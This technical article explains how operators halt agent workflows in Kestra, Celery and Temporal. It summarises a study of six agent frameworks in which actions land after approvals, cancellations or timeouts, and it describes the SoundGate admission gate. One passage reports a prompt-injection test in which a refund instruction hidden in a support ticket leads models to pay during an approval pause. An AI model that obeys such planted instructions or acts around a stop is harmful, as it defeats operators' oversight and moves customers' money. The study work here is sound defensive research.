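5. If the table is unavailable, hold the job.
6. Repeat the check before each task that causes an effect.

The refund halt from the earlier example takes three rows here because a Kestra flow switch covers only one tenant. The boots refund matches halts 1 and 4, so it waits until the operator lifts both.

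Kestra documents the order in which it checks its limits on simultaneous executions. It checks the flow's limit first, then those of the namespace and each namespace above it, then the tenant's. The first limit reached determines whether the execution waits, is cancelled or fails. For kill switches, the order matters only when two of them prescribe different treatment, and Kestra does not document which one prevails in that case.

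Fairvisor, whose software blocks requests according to an operator's rules, documents a similar table in *Kill Switches*. Each entry has a scope, a value to match, a reason and an expiry time, and the software checks the entries before any other rule. Matches are exact and case-sensitive, so a halt on "Shoe-Shop" would not stop requests from "shoe-shop". Fairvisor also has an override that skips the check for a set time. An operator who adds an override should record its use as carefully as the halts, because it can let through everything they block.

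### Restarting the work that piled up

Suppose the shoe shop stays halted from 10:05 to 14:05 and receives 30 returns an hour. By the time the company has changed the stolen login, 120 refunds are due.

What happens to the 120 refunds in Kestra depends on which control the administrator used. Under KILL, Kestra has already given all 120 executions a final status, and nobody can restart them. Disabling the switch lets new refunds through, but someone has to create 120 new executions to replace the killed ones. Under Maintenance Mode, Kestra holds the requests and starts processing them as soon as the mode ends. For IGNORE, Kestra does not document whether it later processes the messages it ignored.

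Kestra gives no procedure for this backlog, so this order of work is again an inference. The operator should first sort the refunds into those that never started, those that stopped before payment and those that may have been paid. The refunds that never started are the simplest, but some may no longer be due, for instance because staff paid a shopper who complained. The thief may also have entered some of the returns before the halt, so a person should check them.

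A refund that may already have gone through needs to be checked against the payment service's own records. Kestra's *Prevent Duplicate Executions with Correlation IDs* recommends a different safeguard against duplicates. Each execution carries a business identifier, such as the return number, and the flow starts by searching for an earlier successful execution with the same identifier. If it finds one, it skips the work.

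That search would miss the refunds that a halt interrupted. If KILL arrived while the boots payment was under way, the $120 went out but the execution ended as KILLED. The search looks only for successful executions, so it finds none and the new execution pays again. Kestra also warns that two executions started at the same moment can both pass the search, because neither has succeeded yet. An idempotency key that the payment service enforces prevents the second payment in both cases, provided that both executions send the same key.

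The remaining refunds should start gradually. If all 120 run at once and the repair is incomplete, the company will have made 120 bad payments before anyone can check the results. With a limit of five at a time, a person can check the first five before letting the others follow. If each refund takes a minute, the whole backlog then takes 24 minutes. The administrator can set this pace by adding a Kestra concurrency limit to the refund flow before disabling the switch. The limit should queue extra executions, which is the default, because the other two settings would cancel them or mark them as failed.

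A limit of five executions across the whole tenant can deadlock the restart if payments are a separate flow. Five refund executions would take all five places, and each would wait for a payment that can't start until a place is free. Kestra warns that this deadlock produces no error message and does not clear by itself. It would also block the shop's invoices. Limiting only the refund flow avoids the deadlock, because payments then don't count towards the limit.

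## How Celery and Temporal stop jobs that are queued, scheduled or waiting to retry

Kestra does not document what its kill switches do to work that is queued or waiting to retry. Two widely used open-source systems, Celery and Temporal, document this in more detail and handle it very differently. Celery is a job queue for Python programs. It sends each job as a message through a broker, a separate program such as RabbitMQ or Redis that stores messages until a worker takes them. To cancel a job, Celery adds it to a list that every worker keeps. Temporal is a workflow engine with a central server that records the progress of every run, so a stop order changes that record. Companies also use Temporal for AI agents, and T-Systems' *Execution Management*, for example, describes how to stop agents on a platform built on it.

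### Celery's lists of revoked jobs

An operator cancels a Celery job by revoking its ID. According to Celery's *Workers Guide*, Celery broadcasts the command to all workers, and each worker adds the ID to a list in its memory. The job's message stays in the queue. In the original design plan, GitHub user ask's *Revoking tasks2* (2010), a worker skips the message only when it comes off the queue. If 3,000 jobs are ahead of the boots refund when the shop revokes it, the refund's message stays in the queue until a worker reaches it and discards it.

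The lists therefore have to last until then. A worker that restarts copies the revoked IDs from the other workers, but if all the workers restart together, the lists are lost and the revoked jobs run. This could easily happen during an incident, for instance when a developer deploys a fix and restarts everything. An operator can prevent this loss by configuring each worker to save its list to a file.

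Each worker's list is also limited to 50,000 revoked IDs by default. Once the list exceeds that limit, revocations expire after three hours, so a refund revoked in the morning could run in the evening.

The broadcast can also miss workers. Only RabbitMQ and Redis support Celery's control commands, so a company that uses Amazon's SQS as its broker cannot revoke jobs this way. Celery's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that workers with the same name receive commands in turn, so each revocation reaches only one of them. The operator can ask for replies, but Celery has no count of the workers that exist. It also stops waiting after one second by default, so a missing reply may only mean that a worker was slow.

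Since version 5.6, Celery has marked a job as REVOKED as soon as someone revokes it. Earlier versions waited until a worker tried to process the job. The REVOKED status does not prove that every worker has the job's ID on its list of revoked jobs.

### Jobs in a worker's memory

Celery calls jobs that a worker has fetched but not started "reserved", a term unrelated to budget reservations. Telling workers to stop taking jobs from a queue presumably doesn't stop these jobs from running, but revoking them does, because a worker skips any job on its list of revoked jobs.

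Delayed jobs are in the same position. According to Celery's *Calling Tasks*, a worker fetches a delayed job immediately and keeps it in memory until it is due. If the shoe shop used such a delay for its two-day wait, the boots refund would sit in a worker's memory from Tuesday to Thursday while the queue looked empty. Celery advises against delays longer than several minutes, partly because Redis delivers a job again if its delay exceeds a certain timeout, so two workers could hold the same refund.

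Jobs waiting to retry can also be in a worker's memory. In the GitHub discussion *How to purge scheduled tasks?*, a user describes how errors from an outside service sometimes left thousands of jobs waiting to retry. Neither Celery's purge command nor emptying the whole Redis database removed them, and the jobs still ran. The user had an older version, 5.2.1, but the current documentation explains the result. Both commands delete messages from the broker, and the workers had already fetched these.

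Celery recommends stopping all the workers before purging a queue. When a worker disconnects, the broker sends the jobs it had not started to another worker, or to the same one after a restart, so if an operator purges first and then restarts the workers, some of the jobs come back. Stopping the workers halts every tenant's work for a while. The purge command can select queues but not tenants, and Celery (2026) warns that it cannot be undone. If the three shops share a queue, purging the shoe shop's refunds also deletes those of the toy shop and the bookshop.

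Developers can reduce the danger from forgotten jobs by giving each one an expiry time. A worker that receives an expired job marks it as revoked instead of running it. But a halt that lasts past the expiry time will also cancel legitimate refunds.

### Revoking all of one tenant's jobs

Celery can revoke jobs by a stamped header, a label that the company attaches to each job, such as "tenant: shoe-shop". One command makes the workers skip every job with that label, so the operator doesn't need a list of job IDs. This is Celery's closest equivalent to a kill switch for one tenant.

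Revocation by label is less durable than revocation by ID. According to Celery, workers lose the revoked labels when they restart and someone has to enter them again, because the file that preserves revocations currently stores only job IDs. If one worker restarts, it could start paying the shoe shop's refunds again while the others still skip them.

Every job, including retries, also has to carry the label. Celery's change log for version 5.3 lists a fix for a bug involving these labels and retries, so a company with an older version should test whether a retried job keeps its label. Revocation discards jobs instead of holding them, so someone has to create the legitimate refunds again, as after Kestra's KILL.

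### The danger of killing a worker process

Revoking a job does not stop it if it is already running. Celery's terminate option kills the process running the job, but by the time the signal arrives, that process may have finished the job and started another. An order to stop a refund at the shoe shop could then kill a payment for the bookshop. According to Celery's documentation, the option is a last resort for stuck jobs and programs must never use it automatically, so it can't be used for a kill switch that a rule can trigger.

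Killing a process can also leave it unclear whether a change was saved to the company's own database. Celery's forced shutdown can interrupt a Python program at almost any point. With some database software, the program then cannot tell whether the save failed or whether it succeeded and the shutdown interrupted the cleanup. Some companies configure Celery to run a job again if its worker dies, which creates the same risk of a double payment as resubmitting tasks in Kestra.

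A normal shutdown is safer because the worker finishes its running jobs before it exits. But it affects every tenant, and unstarted jobs go back to the broker and run when the workers restart.

### Cancelling and terminating in Temporal

In Temporal, the boots refund would be one run of a workflow. Its steps, such as reading the order or calling the payment service, are called activities. Temporal keeps the run's timers and retries on its server, so they do not depend on one worker's memory.

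An operator can cancel or terminate a run, according to Temporal's *Cancellation and termination*. The company's developers write the cleanup that follows a cancellation, such as a message telling the shopper that her refund will be late. Temporal records who ordered the cancellation or termination and why.

Celery's terminate option kills a process, but Temporal's only closes the run on the server. According to an answer in the Temporal forum thread *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?*, the server does not notify the workers, and any activity already running continues. If an operator terminates the boots refund during the payment, Temporal shows the run as terminated, but the shopper may still get her $120.

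The server normally delivers a cancellation to a running activity when the activity sends a heartbeat, a short message showing that it is still working. An activity that sends no heartbeats runs to completion. In the example code in Temporal's *Cancellation*, an activity sends a heartbeat every half second and receives an error if it has been cancelled. If a whole agent loop runs as one activity, the developer can make it send a heartbeat before each tool call and check for a cancellation before the next payment.

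Temporal's *Activity Operations* warns that a successful response to an operator's request means the server has accepted it, not that the activity has stopped. But when an activity is waiting to retry, no attempt is running, so a cancellation closes the activity at once, without needing a heartbeat. In the boots example, this applies during the ten minutes after the payment service replied that it was overloaded.

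Temporal can also pause a run, which is useful when someone wants to investigate a refund. Temporal's *Workflow Pause* says that no new steps or retries start during a pause, though activities already running continue. An operator can pause only one run at a time, so pausing is of little use for halting a whole shop. Pausing can also delay a cancellation, because a paused run acts on the request only after someone resumes the run. Termination works immediately, even on a paused run.

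### Stopping many runs with one query

A Temporal batch operation can cancel, terminate or send a signal to every run that matches a query. A signal is a message that the workflow's code can act on. Temporal's *Batch Processing Patterns* gives the example of terminating all running workflows of one type. The company can halt one tenant, such as the shoe shop, by querying for the shop's name, but only if it has already stored that name with each run as a searchable attribute.

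According to Temporal's *System limits*, the hosted version allows one batch job at a time in each namespace, a separate area for a set of workflows, and each job handles at most 50 runs a second. Tenzer's *Temporal Batch Operations Primer*, a post on a personal blog, says both limits can be raised and gives 200 operations a second as an example. With the default settings, if an operator starts a batch for the shoe shop and then finds the same fault at the toy shop, the toy shop's batch has to wait for the first to finish.

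A query can also miss runs. Temporal gives paused runs the status "Paused", so a query for "Running" leaves them out. The batch probably also misses runs that start after it has collected its list. The operator should therefore prevent new starts first, run the batch, and then repeat the query until it returns no runs. If the query was wrong, stopping the batch halfway does not reverse the operations it has already performed.

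T-Systems' agent platform has a "Stop All" button that administrators can limit to one agent or one tenant. T-Systems says the response gives how many runs were cancelled and how many failed to cancel. An operator can follow up on the failures, but the counts don't prove that every activity has ended. When an ordinary user presses stop in a chat, the platform sends a signal to the workflow, which checks for it at the next turn of the agent loop.

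### Schedules and child workflows

Cancelling every run doesn't stop a schedule from creating new ones. In Temporal, a schedule exists separately from the runs it starts. According to Temporal's *Schedule*, pausing or deleting a schedule doesn't affect existing runs, and pausing a run leaves the schedule active. To stop both, an operator has to pause or delete the schedule and separately cancel the existing runs.

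The operator should pause the schedule first and check for waiting runs afterwards, because cancelling one run can let another start. Suppose the shoe shop's invoice workflow starts every hour, and the 10:00 run is still going at 11:00. By default, Temporal skips the 11:00 run. If the company has chosen to queue overlapping runs instead, the 11:00 run waits for the 10:00 run to close, and can start when the operator cancels that run at 11:10.

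Temporal can pause a schedule automatically when one of its runs fails or times out. A run that an operator cancels or terminates does not count as a failure, so the schedule stays active. Shutting down the Temporal service does not replace pausing a schedule, because when the service comes back, the schedule can start runs it missed, by default up to a year late. If a company shut the service down on Friday and restarted it on Monday, the weekend's invoice runs could start then, depending on the rule for overlapping runs.

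Child workflows are another way for work to continue. A workflow can start others, for example one child for each of 40 returns. Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* describes three settings for what happens to a child when its parent closes:

- Terminate, the default, closes the child immediately.
- Request Cancel asks the child to stop and lets it clean up.
- Abandon leaves the child running.

Developers choose the setting for each child, and they may have a good reason to choose Abandon, such as letting a long report finish after the workflow that started it has ended. But if the child handles a payment, Abandon means it can still make the payment after the parent is terminated. With the default setting, the child closes, but a payment activity that is already running can still finish. According to Temporal's Java documentation, under one setting a cancellation request may not reach the child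 if the parent exits first. Storing the shop's name on the children as well as the parents lets a batch query find the children directly.

### An example with 10,000 refunds

At 10:05, the company learns that someone has stolen the shoe shop's login. The shop has 10,000 unfinished refund jobs of $120 each. In Celery, 8,000 are in the queue, 500 have been fetched by workers but not started, 1,000 are delayed, 480 are waiting to retry and 20 are running. The table shows what each kind of stop does, assuming that every worker receives the command and none restarts.

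| Method | 8,000 in the queue | 1,980 fetched, delayed or waiting to retry | 20 running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purge the queue | Deleted, along with other shops' jobs | Stay in the workers' memory and run | Continue |
| Revoke by ID | Skipped, if the company has their IDs | Skipped, if the company has their IDs | Continue |
| Revoke by header | Skipped | Skipped, if they carry the label | Continue |
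| Halt flag | Held or discarded by the worker | Held or discarded by the worker | Continue to their next check |

Purging alone leaves up to 2,000 refunds, worth $240,000. Revoking by ID stops more of them, and 10,000 IDs fit within the default limit of 50,000. Celery accepts a list of IDs in one command and documents no rate limit for it, so finding the IDs will probably take longer than revoking them. Any refund the thief enters after the operator makes the list will still run.

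In Temporal, the same refunds are 10,000 open runs, all recorded on the server. At the documented rate of 50 a second, a batch takes 200 seconds to send the cancellations, and the workers keep paying refunds in the meantime. If the workers complete five refunds a second, starting from the opposite end of the list, they and the batch get through 55 runs a second and meet after about 182 seconds. By then, the workers would have paid about 900 refunds, or roughly $109,000. At Tenzer's example rate of 200 cancellations a second, they would have paid about 240 refunds, or $29,000. The real figure could be higher, because a cancelled workflow stops only when a worker processes the request.

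A halt flag avoids most of this delay. The flag is one entry, "shoe shop: halted", in a database table like the one in the Kestra example, and every worker reads it before starting a job. Setting it takes one operation, whether the shop has ten jobs or 10,000. The flag stops fetched, delayed and retried jobs, because they all must pass the check before they run. It also stops later jobs, runs started by a schedule and child workflows, provided each begins with the same check. Only the 20 refunds already running can still go out, totaling at most $2,400, and a second check just before payment would stop some of them.

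In *revoking or removing queued messages*, a 2010 discussion on RabbitMQ's mailing list, a participant suggested queuing only a reference to a document. The worker then has to request the document, and the system can return a cancellation notice instead.

The company has to write this check itself and decide what a worker does with a halted job. If the worker puts the job straight back in the queue, another worker takes it a moment later, and the jobs circulate until the halt ends. Celery's delayed retries put the jobs back in the workers' memory and may use up each job's allowed attempts. It is simpler to save the job's details in a table of held work and remove the message from the queue. In Temporal, the workflow can wait for a signal to resume. The operator can later send that signal in a batch, and the limit of 50 a second then helps by spreading the restart over 200 seconds.

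The flag and the batch also work well together. The operator sets the flag at 10:05 to prevent further refunds from starting, so it no longer matters much whether the batch takes one minute or ten. The operator then cancels the fraudulent runs once someone has sorted them from the legitimate ones.

### The gap between the check and the start

A halt can still arrive just after a worker checks the flag. If the worker rereads the flag at every check, the halt may take effect within a few milliseconds. If it caches the flag for 30 seconds to reduce database load, the delay can be up to 30 seconds. At five refunds a second, that lets through up to 150 refunds, or $18,000.

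A database lock can close the gap by making halts and job starts happen one at a time. The worker locks the shop's entry, reads the flag, marks the job as running if there is no halt, and releases the lock. The operator's halt command needs the same lock to change the flag. Once the halt is set, the worker sees the flag and does not start the job. Any job that got through before the halt is already marked as running.

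The lock doesn't stop those running jobs, but it gives the operator a complete list of them. In the example, the operator knows at 10:05 that exactly 20 refunds could still go out and can check each one with the payment service. Without the lock, a worker might have read the flag before the halt and not yet marked its job, so the list could miss one or two jobs.

Holding the lock until the payment service replies would give a stronger guarantee that no payment is under way when the halt takes effect. But if the service took 30 seconds to reply, the halt and any other refunds at the shop would have to wait for the lock. A separate check at the point that accepts the payment, like the fence that Zhu and Wang describe, avoids delaying the halt.

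### When the worker cannot read the flag

If the database that stores the flag fails or becomes unreachable, the worker can't check whether a halt is in force. It can either block the job (failing closed) or start it anyway (failing open).

If the system refuses work when it can't read the flag, a database fault stops all the shops even though nobody ordered a halt. If it allows the work, a halt has no effect until the database recovers. The database may well fail just when a halt is needed, because an agent that floods the company's systems with requests could overload it. Someone who wants to keep a fraudulent workflow running would also have a reason to attack it.

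For refunds, refusing is usually the less harmful mistake. If the database is down for five minutes, refusing delays shoppers' money by five minutes. If workers carry on during that outage while a halt is in force, they can pay 1,500 refunds, worth $180,000. The choice is harder for a payroll run just before the bank's deadline, because refusing could leave every employee unpaid overnight. The company could have a person approve that run by another route.

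A company can also let workers keep using the last value they read for a short time. With a limit of 20 seconds, a brief network fault does not interrupt refunds, and at most 100 refunds go out if someone orders a halt during the fault. After 20 seconds, the workers refuse further refunds. If the last value was "halted", they should keep refusing until they can read a new one. The rule can also differ by step, so that an agent continues to read orders and draft messages while it waits for permission to pay.

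Celery's revocation lists in effect fail open. A worker that loses its in-memory list of revoked IDs runs those jobs as if nobody had revoked them. Temporal comes closer to failing closed for new work, because workers get their tasks from the server that holds the record of cancellations. Workers that cannot reach the server receive no new tasks, although activities already running can continue.

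## A test of six agent frameworks for actions that land after a stop

A halt flag prevents new jobs from starting, but agents that are already running have to be stopped by other means. Many developers build agents with a framework, a code library that supplies the agent loop and usually some controls for interrupting it. These controls can cancel a run, give it a time limit, or pause it until a person approves an action. In *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint of July 2026, Khan tested whether they prevent the agent's actions from taking effect. None of the six frameworks passed every test.

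### Four conditions and six frameworks

Khan's tests and his proposed repair rest on four conditions for a real stop:

1. An action that needs approval does not happen until somebody has decided.
2. An action that somebody has rejected never happens.
3. A run that resumes after a pause does not repeat an action it has already carried out.
4. Once somebody has cancelled a run, or its time limit has expired, none of its actions take effect any more.

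Khan judges all four at the commit point, after which a program can no longer withdraw an effect. A refund agent therefore passes if it keeps calculating after a cancellation but issues no refund.

The frameworks were LangGraph (1.2.7), its JavaScript edition LangGraph.js (1.4.7), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI (1.15.1). Khan chose them because they schedule work differently. LangGraph runs actions in groups, LlamaIndex Workflows reacts to events, Microsoft's framework passes messages between parts of a program, and OpenAI's lets a model request several tools in one turn. CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so Khan left it out of the approval tests.

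In the main tests, a script replaces the AI model and gives the framework the same plan every time. With a live model, a clean result might only mean that the model never issued two actions at once. Khan got the same verdicts in at least three separate computing environments. The scripted tests show what a framework allows, but not how often it happens in practice.

### An action that runs beside a pending approval

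Suppose the refund agent plans two actions for the boots: a $120 refund and a message telling the shopper that her money is on its way. The developer requires approval only for the refund.

1. The model requests both actions in one turn, and the framework starts both.
2. The refund reaches the approval and pauses.
3. The message has no approval of its own, so it goes out while the shop's manager is still reading the request.
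4. The manager rejects the refund, but the shopper already has a message promising her $120.

The framework paused only one branch of the work, but the manager may have assumed that everything was waiting. All five frameworks that offer approval before an action let the neighbouring action run. In LangGraph, that action finishes before the program that started the run regains control, so even an instant rejection would come too late. Khan tested pauses from zero to two seconds, and the action ran during the pause in all 20 repetitions at each length. In a demonstration with a real web request, the request reached a local server 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

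Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows to find out which actions a pause in LangGraph holds back. Each workflow had three to eight parts, including one approval and one to three effects. LangGraph runs all the parts that are ready in one step and starts the next step when they have all finished.

| Position of the effect | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Same step as the approval, on another branch | 577 of 577 |
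| Later step, on another branch | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

A developer can therefore avoid the problem in LangGraph by placing the message after the approval. If the message is instead in a later step on another branch, it would wait for the manager's decision but could presumably still go out after a rejection, unless the developer makes it depend on the answer. The developer has less control over the order when the model chooses which tools to call together, as in the OpenAI Agents SDK.

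### An action repeated on resumption

LangGraph divides a workflow into nodes, which are blocks of code. When a node asks for approval and gets an answer, LangGraph runs that node again from its first line. If one node pays the $120 and then asks the manager whether to add a voucher as an apology, LangGraph runs the payment code again after the manager answers.

1. The node sends the payment.
2. It asks about the voucher and pauses.
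3. The manager approves the voucher.
4. LangGraph restarts the node, which pays another $120 before it reaches the manager's answer.

Both editions of LangGraph repeated the action. In the random workflows, the node with the approval restarted all 1,000 times, but each effect in a completed node happened only once. Putting the payment and the approval question in separate nodes would therefore avoid the second payment. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, also recommends in *durable execution* that developers wrap effects in "tasks". When a workflow resumes, LangGraph retrieves the tasks' saved results instead of carrying out the actions again.

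LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK passed this test because they save the results of completed work and load them when a run resumes. In LlamaIndex, this protects only completed steps. According to LlamaIndex's *durable workflows*, a step interrupted partway runs again from the start, so its effects must be safe to repeat, like a payment with an idempotency key.

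Protection that works during an ordinary pause can fail after a crash. In an August follow-up, *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) killed a running LangGraph 1.2.9 process and found that it repeated work it had already recorded as complete. CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated completed work when he restored a saved run, contrary to its documentation.

The follow-up also tested several processes answering the same approval at once. Every process carried out the approved action in 36 of the 40 combinations, and nearly all did so in the other four. If a manager double-clicks "Approve" and the two clicks reach different servers, the shop could pay the refund twice. Recording the approval in a database doesn't prevent this unless the system also lets only one process use that approval.

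### An action that lands after a cancellation

Many tools are blocking, which means that the program running them can do nothing else until they finish. Frameworks often move such a tool to a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest. A cancellation then goes wrong as follows:

1. The agent calls the payment tool, and the framework starts it on a separate thread.
2. The operator cancels the run.
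3. The framework reports that it has cancelled the run, but the thread continues.
4. The thread sends the $120.

All five Python frameworks let the action land after the cancellation, but LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK stopped correctly when the tool was asynchronous. Asynchronous Python code gives up control while it waits, and Python can deliver the cancellation at that point. LangGraph.js failed even with asynchronous code, because JavaScript cannot interrupt an asynchronous operation once it has started.

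The same refund tool can therefore be stoppable or not, depending on how a developer wrote it, and the operator sees "cancelled" either way. Rewriting a tool in the asynchronous style only helps if the stop arrives before the tool sends the request.

Some documentation describes this limit. *Airlock* notes that cancelling a LangGraph run stops its worker, though a tool call may already have started. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets the receiver of a cancellation ignore it. An operator whose agent calls a payment tool through this protocol therefore can't assume that a cancellation will stop the payment.

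### An action that lands after a timeout

A time limit causes the same problem without anyone pressing a button. If the refund tool has a 30-second limit and the payment service takes 40 seconds, the framework reports a timeout after 30 seconds, and the refund still goes through ten seconds later.

If the agent treats the timeout as a failure, it may send a second refund. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate effects, gave agents the rule that a timed-out action may already have taken effect. They should check before repeating it and report the outcome as uncertain if they cannot find out. The opposite mistake is to assume the refund went through and charge the shopper $120 to reverse it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls this an orphaned compensation, a correction issued while the outcome of the original action is unknown.

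The six frameworks differed most on timeouts. LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework let the action land after the deadline. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. The late actions in those two frameworks therefore show a weakness in a common workaround rather than a broken timeout feature.

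LlamaIndex Workflows stopped in time. OpenAI Agents SDK rejects a time limit on a blocking tool, so a developer learns during construction that the limit would not work. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the work had finished and taken effect. This is less misleading than an early report, but the caller waits past the deadline and the payment still goes through.

| Framework | Runs beside a pending approval | Repeats on resumption | Lands after cancellation | Lands after a timeout |
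|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | With a blocking tool | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | With a blocking tool | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | With a blocking tool | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | With a blocking tool | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | No result | Yes | Lands before the timeout report |

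### How often models ask for two actions at once

An action can run while another awaits approval only if the agent plans both together. Khan measured how often models do this using ten tasks he wrote. Each task offered one risky tool, such as one for making transfers, and two harmless lookup tools. He ran each task 100 times per model, stopping each time before the risky tool could act.

GPT-4o requested the risky action together with a harmless one in 14 percent of the runs in which it used the risky tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 percent. The rates varied widely by task. GPT-4o requested the two actions together in 75 percent of runs on a cleanup task and never on a transfer task, where Claude's rate was 34 percent.

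Results also depended on the service used to reach a model. Through OpenRouter, which gives access to many models, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama almost never combined the actions. Khan then removed the risky tool, leaving no reason for caution. GPT-4o still requested both lookups at once in 12 of 15 trials, but the other three models never did in 90 trials, so their low rates were not a sign of caution. Through another provider, Llama 3.3 combined the actions 8 percent of the time overall and 90 percent of the time on the cleanup task. A newer Gemini model, tested directly with Google, did so 2 percent of the time, and a newer DeepSeek model never did on the company's own service.

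Next, Khan connected live models to LangGraph and let the actions run against test tools. He used three tasks that were likely to provoke the failure and ran each one 100 times per model.

| Model | Runs in which the action happened during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

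Whenever a model requested the actions together, the risky one ran before anyone could approve or reject it. Khan acknowledges that this follows almost automatically from the test's layout. His workflow put the approval and the risky action on separate branches, and LangGraph runs both. The 18 percent total therefore measures how the models plan. If the approval had come directly before the risky action on the same branch, LangGraph would have held the action, as it did in the random workflows.

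Two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, account for 189 of the 215 cases, so the total is weak evidence about the models companies would choose now. GPT-4o had similar results in two other frameworks, with cases in 121 of 300 LlamaIndex Workflows runs and 143 of 300 LangGraph.js runs. The framework therefore seems to matter less than the model and task.

The results were different on tasks that Khan did not write. He ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline, and recorded 431 turns in which they used tools. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. In 71 turns they requested an action that would need approval, never together with a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more such actions at once in nine of its 52 turns of this kind, but Claude never did.

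An agent that usually acts one step at a time may request both changes at once when a job needs two. Khan gave GPT-4o five operations that each needed two actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, and the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. In τ-bench, 45 of the 115 reference solutions for the shop and 15 of the 50 for the airline contain at least two changes. The boots job also needs two, a refund and a message.

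An attacker can also get a model to pair a refund with lookups. Khan hid a refund instruction in a support ticket and ran each of four models 100 times. GPT-4o followed the instruction and paired the refund with lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. LangGraph carried out the refund during the pause in all 121 of those runs.

These figures do not measure how often such failures occur in companies' real workflows. Khan found 13 reports of related failures in the public issue trackers of three frameworks, including one about a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after someone had cancelled it. None of the reports describes an action that took effect while a person was still deciding. Operators may not notice such actions or may blame the tool, but the reports provide no evidence that such actions happen in real workflows.

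### What Temporal prevents

Moving the agent to a workflow engine removes one of the four failures. Khan repeated his tests on Temporal (server version 1.31.2), which delivers cancellations to running activities through heartbeats. He switched off automatic retries so they could not cause a duplicate.

Temporal did not repeat a completed action in the test. An activity produced its effect, and the run then waited for approval. Khan shut down the worker, sent the decision and started a new worker, which had to rebuild the run from its recorded history. Temporal supplied the recorded result instead of running the activity again.

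In the first of the remaining three failures, an activity on a parallel branch took effect while the run was waiting for a decision, so a rejection came too late. Khan does not treat this as a broken promise, since Temporal's documentation does not imply that waiting in one branch pauses the others. In the second, a blocking activity without heartbeats still took effect after a cancellation, while the same activity with heartbeats stopped. In the third, an activity that exceeded its time limit took effect after the caller had seen the timeout.

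Temporal can reuse only the results it has recorded. If a worker crashes after issuing a refund but before reporting the result, a retry can issue the refund again, so each refund still needs an idempotency key.

### SoundGate, an admission check at the point of effect

Khan argues that pausing one branch can never be enough when two actions run at the same time. Either the second action waits until every approval in its step has an answer, so the framework gives up running them in parallel, or it goes ahead during the pause. The only other possibility is an admission check just before each effect, made by a component that does not depend on the step's schedule. A framework could include such a check, but Khan built his as a separate program, SoundGate, so that it can serve several frameworks without waiting for their developers.

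The developer puts a short wrapper around each tool that has effects, 22 lines in Python. Before the tool acts, the wrapper sends SoundGate the run's identifier, an idempotency key for the action and a note of whether it needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If SoundGate has already released the same action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
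3. If somebody has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only if SoundGate releases the action. If the operator cancels the boots run while the payment tool is still preparing its request on a separate thread, the thread continues as before. But when its wrapper requests permission, SoundGate denies the request and the $120 stays with the shop. If LangGraph restarts a node that has already made its payment, SoundGate blocks the second payment as a duplicate.

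During an approval, the wrapper pauses only the actions marked as needing approval, not the whole run. In the boots example, the message to the shopper would still go out unless the developer marked it too. Khan marked the risky action in the tests, so part of the improvement comes from attaching the approval to the right action. SoundGate holds the action even if the framework's scheduler has already started it.

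With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs produced an effect during the pause. SoundGate also blocked every failure that Khan had reproduced in the six frameworks. When he killed it in the middle of a run and restarted it, it still refused duplicates and runs that had been cancelled, because it can save each decision to disk before replying. If the wrapper can't reach SoundGate, the tool does nothing.

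Khan proved mathematically that a model of the admission rules satisfies the four conditions, and found no difference between the model and the actual program over 12 million operations. This work uncovered two errors in earlier versions, one of which could release the same action twice. The proof covers only the rules, not the whole program or the network around it.

### What the gate costs and what can pass it by

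On τ-bench's shop tasks, SoundGate delayed each write (an action that changes something) by a median of 1.1 milliseconds and at most 3.3, in conversations that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. Saving every decision to disk raises the delay to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is still negligible for a refund. In that mode, one copy of SoundGate handled about 12,000 actions a second with 128 programs connected.

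SoundGate allowed all 20 writes in the τ-bench test. Eight of the 20 tasks had different outcomes with SoundGate than without it, five worse and three better. Khan attributes this to randomness in the models, which is plausible since SoundGate refused nothing. Twenty tasks are too few to rule out a small loss of quality.

Finding every tool that needs the wrapper is a larger burden. The guarantees hold only if every effect passes through SoundGate, and a refund tool that a developer forgot to wrap pays without any check. Khan's remedy is to have the operating system block all network connections from the tools except those to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error instead of paying silently. The tools can't reach the payment service either, so the operator needs another program to send the payments that SoundGate releases. Files and memory shared between programs need separate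 restrictions.

SoundGate also can't recall an action after releasing it, and a crash can leave a released action undone. Suppose SoundGate releases the refund and the worker crashes before paying it. SoundGate then rejects the next attempt as a duplicate, so the shopper never gets her money unless somebody compares SoundGate's records with the payment service's. This follows from rule 2, which prevents double payments at the risk of missed payments.

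The choice of idempotency key matters for the same reason. If the shop builds the key from the order number alone, SoundGate will refuse a legitimate second refund for another item in that order. If the agent creates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate won't recognise duplicates. Khan recommends naming the intended action in the key or deriving the key from the action's details, because either key stays the same when a framework repeats the code.

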